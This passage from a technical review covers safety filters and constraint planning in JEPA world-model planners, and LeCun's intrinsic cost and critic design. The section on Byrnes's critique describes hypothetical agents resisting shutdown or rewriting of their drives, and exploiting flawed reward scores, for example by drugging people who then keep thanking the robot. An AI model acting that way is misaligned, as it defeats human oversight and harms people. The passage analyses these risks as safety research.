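The same kind of network can also enforce a rule during planning. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues decoded the balls' positions from every predicted embedding and added the penalty

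λ · Σₜ Σⱼ max(0, 2r − ‖pₜ − qₜⱼ‖₂)²,

where r is the radius of a ball, pₜ is the decoded position of the controlled ball and qₜⱼ that of the j-th other ball. The penalty is positive only if two balls overlap in the forecast. The table shows the results of models trained on 50,000 episodes, without and with the penalty.

| Other balls | Episodes without a collision | Final distance to the target | Success |
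|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% / 99.0% | 4.00 / 4.01 | 95.1% / 97.9% |
| 3 | 86.0% / 92.9% | 5.07 / 5.35 | 63.6% / 66.2% |
| 5 | 79.8% / 90.6% | 4.87 / 5.50 | 63.7% / 65.3% |

With five other balls, the penalty roughly halved the collisions, but the controlled ball ended farther from its target, so success barely rose. Nearly one episode in ten still included a collision. Poor position estimates may explain some of these, because a collision penalty depends on the positions of both the controlled ball and the ball it might hit. In related models, a linear readout located the controlled ball almost perfectly regardless of how many others there were, but the correlation between its estimates and the other balls' true positions fell from 0.99 with one other ball to 0.67 with six.

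### Calibrated margins in JEPA-Shield

If the decoded distance may be wrong by 4 cm, a planner can be set to require 14 cm instead of 10. The margin is hard to choose. Kim and colleagues measure it on held-out recordings, for simulated vehicles that must park without hitting anything or leaving the permitted area. A tractor with a trailer must also avoid jackknifing, in which the trailer folds against the tractor.

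The world model is a frozen LeWorldModel that uses images from an overhead camera. One added network converts the predicted embeddings into the vehicle's future positions and headings, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The planner can then check its plans against its rules in physical space.

The margin comes from split conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. For each of 1,000 held-out recordings, Kim and colleagues compute

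R = max over h and k of |eₕₖ| / σₕₖ,

where eₕₖ is the error in coordinate k (such as the heading) at step h, and σₕₖ is the largest such error in the training data. They sort the 1,000 scores and take the 951st smallest, q. If a new plan resembles the recordings, then with a probability of at least 95%, all its errors are at most qσₕₖ.

For example, if q is 0.8 and σₕₖ is 0.5 m for a position coordinate, the vehicle may be up to 0.4 m from its predicted position along that coordinate. The planner must check every pose within such limits. For a trailer, a small error in the heading swings the rear sideways, so the area to check can be wide even when the predicted path is nearly straight.

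The shield then decides how much of a plan to keep:

1. Check that stopping immediately is safe.
2. Keep the plan's first action, follow it with a stop, and check all the poses that the margins allow.
3. Add the next action and check again, until a check fails or the plan ends.
4. Return the longest version that passed, together with its stop.

Each of the three environments had 96 test scenarios. The third is a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. The "penalty" planner estimates clearance to obstacles directly from the embeddings and penalises plans with negative clearance.

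| Planner | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car, photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on estimated clearance | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| JEPA-Shield without the margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| JEPA-Shield | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |

The full JEPA-Shield system broke no rule in any of the 288 trials. The penalty planner broke one in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of trials in the three environments. The penalty planner also decodes safety differently, so JEPA-Shield's ablations are the more informative comparison. Without the shield, 34.4% of the tractor-trailer trials were unsafe. With the shield but without the margins, some violations occurred in the first two environments.

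The formal guarantee is narrower than these results may suggest. It gives a 95% probability that a single plan follows the rules if the vehicle executes it without replanning, whereas the tested system replans after every 0.2-second block of actions. It applies only at the end of each block, and at top speed the vehicle travels 30 cm from one block's end to the next. It also assumes that the obstacles stand still and that the map of unsafe areas may include safe areas but omits no unsafe ones.

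The guarantee also assumes that the chosen plan resembles the calibration data, which contain the actions of experts and other controllers, not plans selected by a search. The 288 trials, which had no violations, are therefore better evidence than the guarantee, although they are still compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%.

### Filters based on reachability

JEPA-Shield relies on the fact that a slow vehicle is safe once it stops. Stopping doesn't help a robot that has just yanked an open bag of sweets upwards, because the sweets keep moving and spill out. A filter for this task has to recognise states in which the sweets haven't spilled yet but no action can prevent the spill.

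Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, identifies such states. Nakamura and colleagues apply it to a latent world model. They first train a classifier ℓ whose output is positive for safe embeddings and negative for failures, such as sweets on the table. They then define a safety value,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(ẑ′)},

where ẑ′ is the predicted embedding after action a. Suppose no sweet has fallen yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.5, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.4. Then V(z) is −0.4, and a spill is unavoidable. The team trains a network to approximate V, along with a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value. This training uses only the world model's forecasts, so the robot spills nothing more in the process.

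The filter forecasts the result of each action that a person or a policy proposes. If V of the forecast exceeds a threshold (0.3 on the robot), the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

The researchers tested the filter on a Franka arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. The world model was DINO-WM with two cameras, trained on 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled Skittles. People labelled the images that showed a spill.

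The team deliberately trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. A policy trained on careful lifts dropped one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull and slowed sideways swings, but allowed a lift by the open end.

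The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but the predictor had never learned how they move. They also acknowledge that their system has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value network can all be wrong.

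A new rule requires a new value network. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training the filter on many possible rules, each given by an image of a state to avoid. The user can then set a rule with an image while the robot is running.

### Margins in the latent space

A planner can also combine a learned classifier with calibrated margins, as Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) do in *Pixels to Proofs*. Their classifier assigns each embedding a safety score, c. They use held-out images of violations to set a threshold η that only a small, chosen share of violations exceeds. The planner then requires

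c(zₜ) ≥ η + τₜ

at every planned state zₜ, where τₜ is the amount by which prediction errors might lower the score by step t. The planner also computes feedback corrections that keep these errors from growing unchecked.

They tested three rules in simulation, with 35 start-goal pairs per task. The table shows how often each planner followed the rule. The last column gives results for their own version of Nakamura and colleagues' filter.

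| Rule | No constraint | Constraint without error margins | Constraint with margins | Reachability filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher: respect a joint-angle limit | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 0% | 30.6% | 94.3% | 0% |
| Rope: avoid an obstacle | 54.3% | 69.4% | 100% | 37.1% |

On two of the three tasks, a constraint without margins often failed, as it had for JEPA-Shield. The margins required little extra computation, but on the rope task the planner reached its goal slightly less often with them (88.6%) than without them (91.7%).

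The reachability filter kept the arm's joint within its limit but did worse on the rope task than planning without a constraint. This is weak evidence against the method, because a rival team ran its own version and the filter may need tuning for each task. But it shows that the filter's success with one bag of sweets doesn't automatically carry over to other tasks.

As with JEPA-Shield, the proof assumes that errors during execution resemble those in the calibration data. It shows that the embeddings probably stay within the computed margins. Whether all the states within those margins are safe depends on the classifier.

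### How much control an explicit rule gives

A planner with an explicit cost is easier to control than a policy in that people can add or change a rule without retraining the part that pursues the goal. This works best when the rule is in physical units. In JEPA-Shield, for example, an engineer could widen the required clearance by changing a number. A rule learned by a classifier is harder to inspect because its meaning depends on which images people labelled as failures.

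Control also requires the robot to obey the rule, and there is little evidence outside simulation that robots do. Nakamura and colleagues tested a rule on a real robot, and their filter reduced spills but did not eliminate them. *AnySafe* also reports tests on a Franka arm, with rules that users set by image. Nath and colleagues ran their planner on two real arms holding a rope, but without constraints. The perfect records for parking, joint limits and the rope's obstacle all come from simulators, which also supplied the labels for training the safety networks.

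None of the experiments tests a rule like "keep 10 cm from people". JEPA-Shield's guarantee excludes moving obstacles, such as people, and only the bouncing-ball experiment includes obstacles that move independently. A latent filter would also need examples of what to avoid. Nakamura and colleagues could spill sweets 150 times to collect them, but nobody can collect recordings of a robot striking people that way. A distance rule avoids this problem because a program can compute violations from positions alone, but it then depends on how accurately the model locates a moving person and predicts their motion.

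## The intrinsic cost module and why it has not been built

A rule such as "don't spill the sweets" applies to one task, and someone has to supply it. In Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal, the agent has its own permanent rules and drives, in a module called the intrinsic cost. This module scores every state the agent observes or predicts, whatever the task.

### What LeCun specified

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, defines the total cost of a state s as

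C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), with IC(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ICᵢ(s).

IC is the intrinsic cost, and TC is the trainable critic, which predicts future values of IC. Each ICᵢ represents one drive, such as avoiding heat, and uᵢ is its weight. LeCun describes the resulting number as the agent's discomfort, which is high for pain and low or negative for pleasure. The planner generally sums this cost over every step of a predicted plan.

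Each term also has to be differentiable, so that the planner can calculate how a small change in the state would change the cost. A term that equals 1 when the robot's hand touches a stove and 0 otherwise gives the planner no direction to move in. If the term instead rises smoothly as the hand approaches the stove, the planner can backpropagate its gradient through the world model to adjust the actions. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) contrasts this with reinforcement learning. Because the cost function is known, the agent can predict the cost of touching the stove without touching it.

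LeCun prefers specifying an objective to programming a behaviour because an objective is easier to write and works better in unexpected situations. A robot programmed to follow a fixed route to its charger will fail if a box blocks the way, but a robot that minimises the cost of a low battery can look for another route.

### Fixed terms with adjustable weights

The critic is the only part of the cost module that learns. LeCun wants the intrinsic terms closed to both learning and outside modification, so that the agent can't drift toward bad behaviour. His colloquium slides of April 2022 make the same division. One sentence in the paper may mislead readers on this point. When LeCun compares his planning procedure with classical optimal control, he writes that the world model and the cost function are learned, but for the cost function this is true only of the critic.

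The weights can still change, because LeCun's design includes a configurator, a module that prepares the others for each task and sets every uᵢ. Suppose one plan takes the robot past a hot stove and has a heat cost of 5 at a single step. A detour avoids the stove but has an energy cost of 1 at each of three extra steps. With both weights at 1, the totals are 5 and 3, and the robot takes the detour. If the configurator halves the weight on heat and the cost terms stay the same, the totals are 2.5 and 3, and the robot goes past the stove.

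LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives hard to control, including any terms that act as safety guardrails. He therefore suggests adjusting only the weights of the intrinsic terms and keeping more flexible adjustments for the critic. However, he sets no minimum weight, so the configurator could presumably switch a guardrail off by setting its weight to zero. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and doesn't specify how it would learn to choose subgoals.

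### How published planners differ

We know of no implementation of this module in a JEPA planner. In *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026) describe the planning costs of existing JEPA planners with just two terms, the distance to a goal and a measure of prediction uncertainty. In *Interoceptive machine framework*, Candia-Rivera (2026) writes more generally that artificial agents typically don't regulate their own internal state and rely on objectives that people supply. An unpublished or little-known implementation may still exist.

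The next table compares LeCun's examples with the nearest equivalents in the planners described so far.

| Part of the cost | LeCun's proposal | Published latent-space planners |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it, and when | A designer, once | A person, for each task |
| States scored | Every predicted state | Usually only the last one |
| Harm to the robot | Excessive force, extreme heat, electrical or chemical danger | Constraints for single tasks, such as avoiding collisions |
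| Energy | Low reserves, high power use | None found |
| Curiosity | New situations, actions with a visible effect | An exploration bonus in EpicWorldModel |
| Social drives | Seeking company and praise, disliking human pain | None found |
| Behavioural limits | Permanent safety guardrails | Rules and filters for single tasks |

In Meta AI's summary of the proposal, the agent's immediate discomfort also includes violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. A planner that checks a learned safety rule is similar, but someone wrote the rule for a particular robot and task, and the planner does not keep it when the task changes.

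Once the block is on its mark and the arm matches the goal image, a goal-image planner has a cost of zero and nothing left to minimize. An agent with an intrinsic cost might then recharge, explore the room or look for company. LeCun wants this independence, and it also makes the choice of terms in the intrinsic cost a safety question.

### Byrnes's critique

Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who specialises in agents that plan with a learned model. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that whether such an agent is safe depends on what goes into the intrinsic cost, and that nobody knows what to put there.

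Some of the terms LeCun suggests would work against human control. A robot that minimises future hunger has a reason to secure its power supply. It also has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or rewriting its drives, since either could leave it hungry later. Safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of agents with very different goals to find the same means useful, such as staying on and acquiring resources.

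Byrnes argues that removing hunger, pain and curiosity from the list would not solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a useful motive, such as wanting to design a better solar cell, gives it reasons to avoid being shut down and to gain resources. Treating the agent well is not enough either, because people who return kindness have social drives as well as hunger and pain, and the agent would have social drives only if someone built them in.

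LeCun does propose social drives, but only in a few phrases. Byrnes therefore had to guess how an engineer might build them:

1. Record what the robot sees and hears while it moves around.
2. Ask people to rate each video frame for signs such as human joy, praise or pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, and train a network to predict it.
4. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

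The resulting term might give a very low cost to a scene in which people are strapped to beds on a constant supply of drugs and keep thanking the robot. Byrnes sees no strong reason why the agent wouldn't bring this about, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would, and he thinks some failure of this kind is fairly likely.

His technical argument is that two networks would have to judge situations unlike any in their training. The frozen network might give an extremely low cost to a strange input, such as a video the agent has edited until its cost falls. The critic might also underestimate the cost of a plan that nobody has tried. In both cases, the agent's search for low costs leads it toward the errors.

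Tian and colleagues observed the same mechanism in much simpler planners, where executing a plan and scoring the real outcome exposed the errors. This check wouldn't help if the intrinsic cost itself were wrong, because the real outcome would also get a low cost. Someone outside the agent would have to notice that the outcome was bad.

The critique remains a thought experiment about a design that LeCun only sketched, and it concerns agents far more capable than today's latent-space planners. A planner can resist being switched off only if its model predicts that people might switch it off, and a model trained on a few hours of arm movements has no basis for predicting this. The argument about misjudged social scenes requires only a flawed score and a search with enough freedom to exploit it.

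### Replies to the critique

One reader of the post objected that the intrinsic cost would read the agent's latent state, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this was possible but said it raised another problem, because the latent representation would keep changing as the agent learned while the module reading it had to stay the same.

Another reader suggested training a model on many videos of human body language, so that it could judge how a typical person would feel. Byrnes replied that a model trained to predict video frames doesn't produce such judgements on its own. Someone would still have to train it on labelled examples, which is the method he had already described. Pretraining on video would probably make the score more accurate, but the agent could still search for the errors that remain in the score.

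A third objection was that "world model" and "critic" are misleading labels, because in a trained system each module may develop some planning ability and values of its own. Byrnes considers this a separate issue from the failure he describes, in which every module does its intended job and the agent still carries out a harmful plan.

Readers also asked why human drives don't lead to the same disaster. Byrnes guesses that the brain's equivalent of the intrinsic cost would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of pseudocode, and says nobody knows what those lines are. On his account, a good intrinsic cost could exist and might be short.

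LeCun proposes making the module immutable to protect against bad behaviour. This would stop the agent from unlearning any guardrail, good or bad, but it wouldn't help anyone write a good one.

### Possible reasons for its absence

LeCun treated the world model as more urgent than the cost module. He wrote that designing and training the world model was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades, and predicted that the whole architecture would probably take many years to build. It would be natural for researchers to work on the world model first, though LeCun does not give this as a reason for leaving the cost module out.

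Judging by how they work, the standard tests also give researchers little reason to add drives. TwoRoom and Push-T have no battery to run down and nobody to hurt, and a run counts as a success if it reaches the goal. A penalty on energy use could not raise the score, and might lower it by discouraging useful movements.

Byrnes's question about changing embeddings points to a technical difficulty. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, battery level and temperature, and a fixed term penalises low values of the first number. If further training swaps the two numbers, the predictor can adapt and forecast as well as before, but the fixed term now penalises low temperatures and ignores the battery level.

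Engineers can avoid this by freezing the encoder, as Zhou et al. and Assran et al. do, but the encoder then can't learn from new experience. Engineers could also calculate the bodily terms from direct measurements of charge, force and temperature, though the planner would then need a small extra model to predict these measurements. The difficulty therefore applies to terms that depend on vision in an agent that keeps learning, but it can't explain why planners with frozen encoders have no intrinsic cost.

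Social and moral terms face a more basic obstacle. LeCun offers no formula for human joy or pain, and Byrnes argues that nobody has one. In the *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, culture, norms and other people influence the agent by changing its critic. The fixed module would then have to contain less, but a critic that predicts intrinsic costs can learn a norm only if breaking it eventually affects one of the fixed terms.

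A fixed cost is also hard to correct. Someone can replace a misleading goal image before the next run, but an immutable module that rewards the wrong thing keeps doing so. Replacing the module in a new version of the agent would also mean retraining the critic, which learned to predict the old module's output. One of Byrnes's readers was uneasy about making such a module immutable in a deployed agent. No developer of a JEPA planner is known to have given this as a reason for not building the module, so we can only guess whether it influenced them.

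Priorities and benchmarks seem the most likely explanations, because they also explain why the easy terms are missing. A battery term, for example, needs only a sensor and a short formula. The lack of a formula for kindness explains why nobody has built the complete module, but not why nobody seems to have built the easy terms.

### Homeostatic agents

Researchers in another field have built agents with something like that simple half. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to their ideal levels. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review agents that learn to do the same. In its simplest form, the agent's drive is the distance between its internal variables hᵢ and their ideal levels hᵢ*:

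d = √Σᵢ (hᵢ* − hᵢ)².

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive d. Suppose a robot's energy is 3 units too low and its temperature is 4 units too high, so the drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. Charging removes the energy shortage and lowers the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. The reward for charging is smaller because the robot is also too hot; at the ideal temperature, the same charge would have lowered the drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3.

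A weighted sum like LeCun's doesn't automatically work this way. If one term adds 1 for each missing unit of energy and another adds 1 for each degree of excess heat, recharging by 3 units lowers the cost by 3 whatever the temperature is. The configurator would have to change the weights to make cooling down more urgent.

The homeostatic reward also penalises overeating, because taking in more energy than the ideal level increases the drive and makes the reward negative. Yoshida and colleagues state that maximising these rewards over time, with later ones discounted, is equivalent to minimising the discounted deviations from the ideal levels, a result from earlier work by Keramati and Gutkin. A homeostatic agent therefore minimises a fixed internal cost over the long run, much as LeCun's agent should.

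Homeostatic agents can develop complex behaviour without a reward for it. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies because they needed to reach food. LeCun suggests giving a legged robot a specific drive to stand up and walk, but the robot might not need that drive if it has to walk to its charger. Researchers have also trained homeostatic agents on camera images and tested the approach on a physical system.

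However, most of this work uses reinforcement learning without a world model, so the agent learns which actions are harmful by trying them. LeCun's agent is supposed to predict the harm instead. The homeostatic variables are also easy to define, since a designer can measure charge or temperature and choose an ideal level. Yoshida and colleagues cite one study in which agents tracked each other's internal drives, which may lead to helpful behaviour. A robot can't directly measure a person's internal state, so to apply this idea to people, it would still have to recognise joy and pain.

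A homeostatic cost can also be combined with a task. Candia-Rivera proposes the reward

r = r_task − λ · c_H,

where c_H grows as internal variables leave their safe ranges and λ sets its weight. He suggests that this may prevent success at the task from compensating for serious internal instability. But subtraction can't guarantee that, because a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty, as with the safety penalties for planners.

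### Exploration terms in latent planning

Curiosity is the one drive on LeCun's list that has a close equivalent in a JEPA planner. Arnez and Gomez-Villa explain where it would belong by comparing JEPA planners with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts both to reach preferred states and to reduce its uncertainty. In simplified form, the quantity that an active-inference agent minimises when it plans is

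G = a · Σₜ ‖ẑₜ − z_g‖² − Σₜ [h(Zₜ) − k] − b · Σₜ Varₜ,

where a, b and k are constants. The first sum is the familiar distance to the goal. Varₜ is the disagreement among several predictors, which shows how much the model still has to learn about the way the world works. The term h(Zₜ) is the entropy of the future embedding under the plan, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. It can be high even for a well-trained model. A robot may know exactly how drawers open and still not know what is in one.

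Arnez and Gomez-Villa wrote that PLDM already uses disagreement in its planning cost, but that no JEPA world model had yet computed the entropy term. The signs in their comparison with PLDM conflict. Their formula subtracts disagreement, which lowers the cost of uncertain plans, but they write PLDM's cost as the goal distance plus a weighted uncertainty term, which raises it. The two match only if the weight is negative. The paper is theoretical and leaves all experiments to later work.

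EpicWorldModel, which appeared a few months later, nearly supplies the missing term. Its exploration bonus, which helped it find a hidden fridge, is proportional to the variance, U, of its forecasts. Feng and colleagues show that the entropy of the predicted embedding is at most (d/2) · log(2πe · U), where d is the number of dimensions. A plan whose forecasts have high variance may therefore lead to outcomes that the robot can learn from.

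Arnez and Gomez-Villa point out, in discussing how JEPAs are trained, that raising an upper limit on a quantity doesn't necessarily raise the quantity itself. Suppose the forecasts for one plan have a variance of 0.5 in each of two dimensions, and those for another have a variance of 0.99 in one dimension and 0.01 in the other. Both plans get the same bonus because their average variance is 0.5. But if the forecasts follow Gaussian distributions, the second plan's entropy is about 1.6 nats lower. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can be loose and treat the variance as a practical bonus, not as an estimate of entropy.

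Their kitchen experiments suggest that the bonus helps, though less than the new predictor does. Over 60 episodes at four starting distances, LeWorldModel reached the fridge 45.0% of the time. Replacing its single forecast with sampled ones raised success to 71.7%, and adding the bonus raised it to 80.0%. The bonus helped at only one of the four distances, 1.26 metres, where successes rose from 7 to 12 out of 15.

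The bonus still doesn't meet two requirements of LeCun's module. First, its weight is fixed during a run, although the kitchen results suggest lowering it once the robot can see the fridge. In LeCun's design the configurator would adjust the weight, but Feng and colleagues leave automatic adjustment to future work. Second, the bonus depends on a set of forecasts, whereas LeCun writes each intrinsic term as a function of a single state. A single state can't show whether a situation is new unless it includes a record of what the agent has already seen, so a curiosity term would also need the agent's memory or uncertainty as input.

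## How the trainable critic differs from an ordinary value function

The intrinsic cost covers only the present moment. A robot that has just knocked a jug off the shelf above it has an intrinsic cost of zero until the jug lands. LeCun wants the trainable critic to provide a warning by predicting later values of the intrinsic cost. He compares the intrinsic cost with the source of pain and hunger, and the critic with the source of fear and elation. The value function in reinforcement learning already makes this kind of prediction, so the critic may be the same component under another name.

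### The training rule

The critic learns from the agent's own history:

1. At each time τ, the intrinsic cost module stores the time, the state s_τ and its cost IC(s_τ) in the short-term memory.
2. During training, the critic retrieves an old state s_τ and the cost from δ steps later, IC(s_{τ+δ}).
3. Training adjusts the critic, TC, to reduce the loss ‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖².

The stored states can come from the agent's observations or from the world model's predictions during planning. LeCun calls this loss a simple scenario and mentions two richer targets, the expected discounted sum of future costs and the distribution of that sum. The distribution matters when large costs are rare. If one state always leads to a cost of 1 and another leads to a cost of 10 one time in ten and otherwise to no cost, both have an expected cost of 1. A planner that also penalises variance, as LeCun suggests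 for reducing risk, would avoid the second state.

LeCun's notation is inconsistent in one place. In the text, TC(s_τ) is trained to match the later cost, but a figure caption has C(s_τ) instead, which elsewhere means the intrinsic cost plus the critic. If the caption were literally correct, the critic would learn the change in cost. For a robot with a cost of 5 now and 2 later, the critic's target would be −3 instead of 2. LeCun probably uses C loosely in the caption, since the text matches his other descriptions of the critic.

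### Two paths that the targets rank differently

For a fixed way of behaving, and leaving out randomness, a value function satisfies the Bellman equation. Here it is beside the simplest critic target, with both written as costs:

- Simplest critic: TC(s_τ) ≈ IC(s_{τ+δ})
- Value function: V(s_τ) = IC(s_τ) + γV(s_{τ+1})

Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly gives the sum of all future costs, each discounted by γ once for every step of delay. The simplest critic predicts only one of those costs. Suppose a planner has to choose between two states, each the start of a four-step path, with δ = 2 and γ = 0.9:

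| Path | Costs at steps 0 to 3 | Cost two steps ahead | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 1 | 4 | 0.81 · 4 + 0.729 · 1 = 3.97 |
| B | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0.9 · 3 + 0.81 · 3 + 0.729 · 3 = 7.32 |

The simplest critic favours B, and the value function favours A. Without discounting, the total discomfort is 5 for A and 9 for B. The critic would also favour A if δ were one or three steps, so its choice depends on δ, which LeCun leaves open.

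According to LeCun and Meta AI, the agent's ultimate goal is to minimise the intrinsic cost over the long run. The discounted sum fits that goal much better than a single later cost, so the simple loss is best read as an illustration. If the critic is trained to predict the discounted sum, it predicts the same quantity as a value function.

In the slides for an April talk, *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, LeCun (2022) labels the trainable cost "Equivalent to a critic in RL". The paper, which followed in June, compares the critic's training to that in A2C (advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement-learning method.

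### Differences of substance and of name

| | LeCun's critic | Ordinary value function |
|---|---|---|
| What it predicts | One later cost, or a richer target such as the discounted sum | Discounted sum of future rewards |
| Dependence on a policy | Depends on the behaviour recorded in memory | Depends on the policy, unless it estimates the best possible behaviour |
| Source of the target | Costs retrieved from memory | Often the next reward plus the network's own estimate for the next state |
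| Gradients for planning | Available from the critic and from the intrinsic cost | Available from the value network, but usually not from the reward |
| Adjustment to a task | The configurator changes weights or adds inputs | Fixed to one reward, or takes the goal as an input |

The trainable critic's scores depend on the policy that produced its training data. Suppose a robot approached a puddle ten times, steering around it nine times at no cost and driving through it once at a cost of 10. A critic trained with squared error gives the approach a score of 1, the average. This is correct only if the robot keeps behaving the same way. If it now always steers around the puddle, the right score is 0. A value function for a fixed policy has the same limitation, but a value function for the best possible behaviour would give 0 from the start.

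LeCun notes that the stored states may include information about the actions the agent took or imagined. The critic could then learn a score of 0 for steering around the puddle and 10 for driving through it. This kind of critic also has a counterpart in reinforcement learning, the action-value function.

**Bootstrapping.** A network bootstraps when its training target includes its own estimate for a later state. LeCun's paper leaves open whether the critic does this. Every target it spells out uses intrinsic costs alone, but the agent also stores the critic's scores for later training, and A2C critics normally bootstrap. Bandaru (2024), in *Deep Dive into Yann LeCun's JEPA*, writes that the critic's target can't depend on the critic's own future output, which would rule bootstrapping out, but LeCun's paper contains no such rule. The choice matters because a critic, like a learned cost-to-go,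 needs bootstrapping to combine separate histories.

A value network is differentiable, so a planner can follow its gradient just as it would follow the critic's. LeCun's intrinsic cost, which supplies the immediate cost, is a known function, unlike the reward in most reinforcement learning, so the planner has a useful gradient even before the critic has learned anything. This difference is substantive, but it comes from the intrinsic cost module rather than the critic.

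The critic is a weighted sum of learned parts, TC(s) = Σⱼ vⱼ · TCⱼ(s), and the configurator adjusts it to the task by setting each weight vⱼ. LeCun also suggests building the critic as a transformer, so the configurator can change what the critic measures by adding input tokens. Goal-conditioned value functions, which take the goal as an extra input, already do something similar.

The configurator can change the weights inside the intrinsic cost, which makes the stored totals out of date. A value function for one fixed reward doesn't have this problem. If the configurator halves the weight on heat, for example, a stored heat cost of 5 should count as 2.5, but the critic still trains on 5. One solution is to store each drive's cost separately, train one part of the critic for each drive, and combine the predictions using the current weights. LeCun's formula allows this but doesn't require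 it. Even then, the predictions would describe the robot's old behaviour, which may change once heat counts for less.

### Adding the critic's scores along a plan

LeCun's planner generally adds up IC(s) + TC(s) over every step of a predicted plan. If the critic predicts the discounted sum of all later costs, the planner counts the same cost several times.

For example, with γ = 0.9, a cost at step 4 counts once through the intrinsic cost and again through each of the critic's scores at steps 3, 2 and 1. Its total weight is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44, while a cost at step 1 has a weight of 1. A four-step plan with a single cost of 3 at step 1 therefore scores 3, and one with a single cost of 1 at step 4 scores 3.44. The planner picks the first plan, which has three times as much discomfort.

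The simplest critic has a milder version of this problem. With δ = 2, every cost from step 3 to the end of the plan counts twice.

Planners in control usually add up the immediate costs along the plan and use the value function only for the final state, as a cost-to-go. Destrade and colleagues cite earlier work that adds a learned value function to model-predictive control to account for a longer future. LeCun gives the critic the same purpose, writing that it should anticipate long-term outcomes with little use of the computationally demanding world model. His planner could follow the usual approach with a small change to how it sums costs.

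### Whether today's learned costs are critics

The learned costs in JEPA planners already do part of the critic's work, because they let a short rollout take distant consequences into account. Destrade and colleagues, who include LeCun, train theirs by bootstrapping. Written as a cost, their target for a state that isn't the goal is

y = 1 + γV̄(s_{t+1}, g),

where g is the goal and V̄ is the network's current estimate, held fixed for the update. If not having reached g were the agent's only discomfort, this network would be a critic in the strict sense.

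But an agent with several drives would need different predictions. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in 10 steps through a puddle or in 14 steps around it. Each step has an energy cost of 0.1, and the puddle adds an electrical-danger cost of 2. A network that counts steps ranks the puddle route first. A critic that predicts total discomfort without discounting scores the puddle route at 3.0 and the detour at 1.4, so it ranks the detour first.

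LeCun also uses "critic" more broadly. For him, the critic's second role is to make the agent pursue subgoals, and his example is a transformer trained to measure how far a scene is from satisfying a condition such as "is the nut set on the screw?" He also says that an agent can infer a cost by watching an expert, and this cost forms another part of the critic. A network that estimates the number of steps to a goal fits this broader use well, as does the language critic that scores written plans.

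The training rule, however, only teaches the critic to predict discomfort, because the memory it learns from stores intrinsic costs. None of the drives LeCun suggests involves nuts or screws, so the critic could learn to assign a cost to a loose nut only if leaving it loose later caused some discomfort, such as a part falling on the robot. Neither the paper nor the slides explain how one module should learn both to predict discomfort and to measure progress toward an arbitrary subgoal.

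Turning a step-counting network into a critic in the strict sense would mean replacing the 1 in its target with the intrinsic cost:

y = IC(s_t) + γV̄(s_{t+1}).

Bootstrapping would still work for the trainable critic, but the distance formulas would not, because they compare a state with a goal and the critic's target has no goal. The formulas also can't produce negative values, whereas LeCun lets the intrinsic cost go below zero to represent pleasure. The larger obstacle is that the target requires an intrinsic cost module, which no JEPA planner is known to have.

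### What the memory has to store

Roynard (2026) argues in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* that the critic depends on a short-term memory that is too vaguely specified to support it. Building on Bandaru's summary, he writes that the critic needs access to past experience to evaluate predicted states. He describes the memory as an unstructured buffer with no rule for forgetting, no index by time and no way to consolidate what it holds.

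Part of this criticism goes too far. The critic needs stored experience for training, but once trained it can score a predicted state without looking anything up. LeCun's memory can also retrieve a state by time, because every entry includes τ.

That index isn't enough for imagined states. When a planner compares two plans, it predicts a state for the same future time under each. If the memory returned the first state of plan A with a later cost from plan B, the critic would learn a consequence that neither plan has. Each entry would also need to record its plan and whether the agent observed or imagined the state. Otherwise, a plan that succeeds only in the model's predictions could teach the critic that a harmful state is safe.

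LeCun also suggests the memory could interpolate between entries. Suppose a robot stands near the top of a staircase, and the two most similar stored states were followed by costs of 0, when the robot stopped, and 10, when it fell. With equal weights, the memory returns 5, which matches neither outcome.

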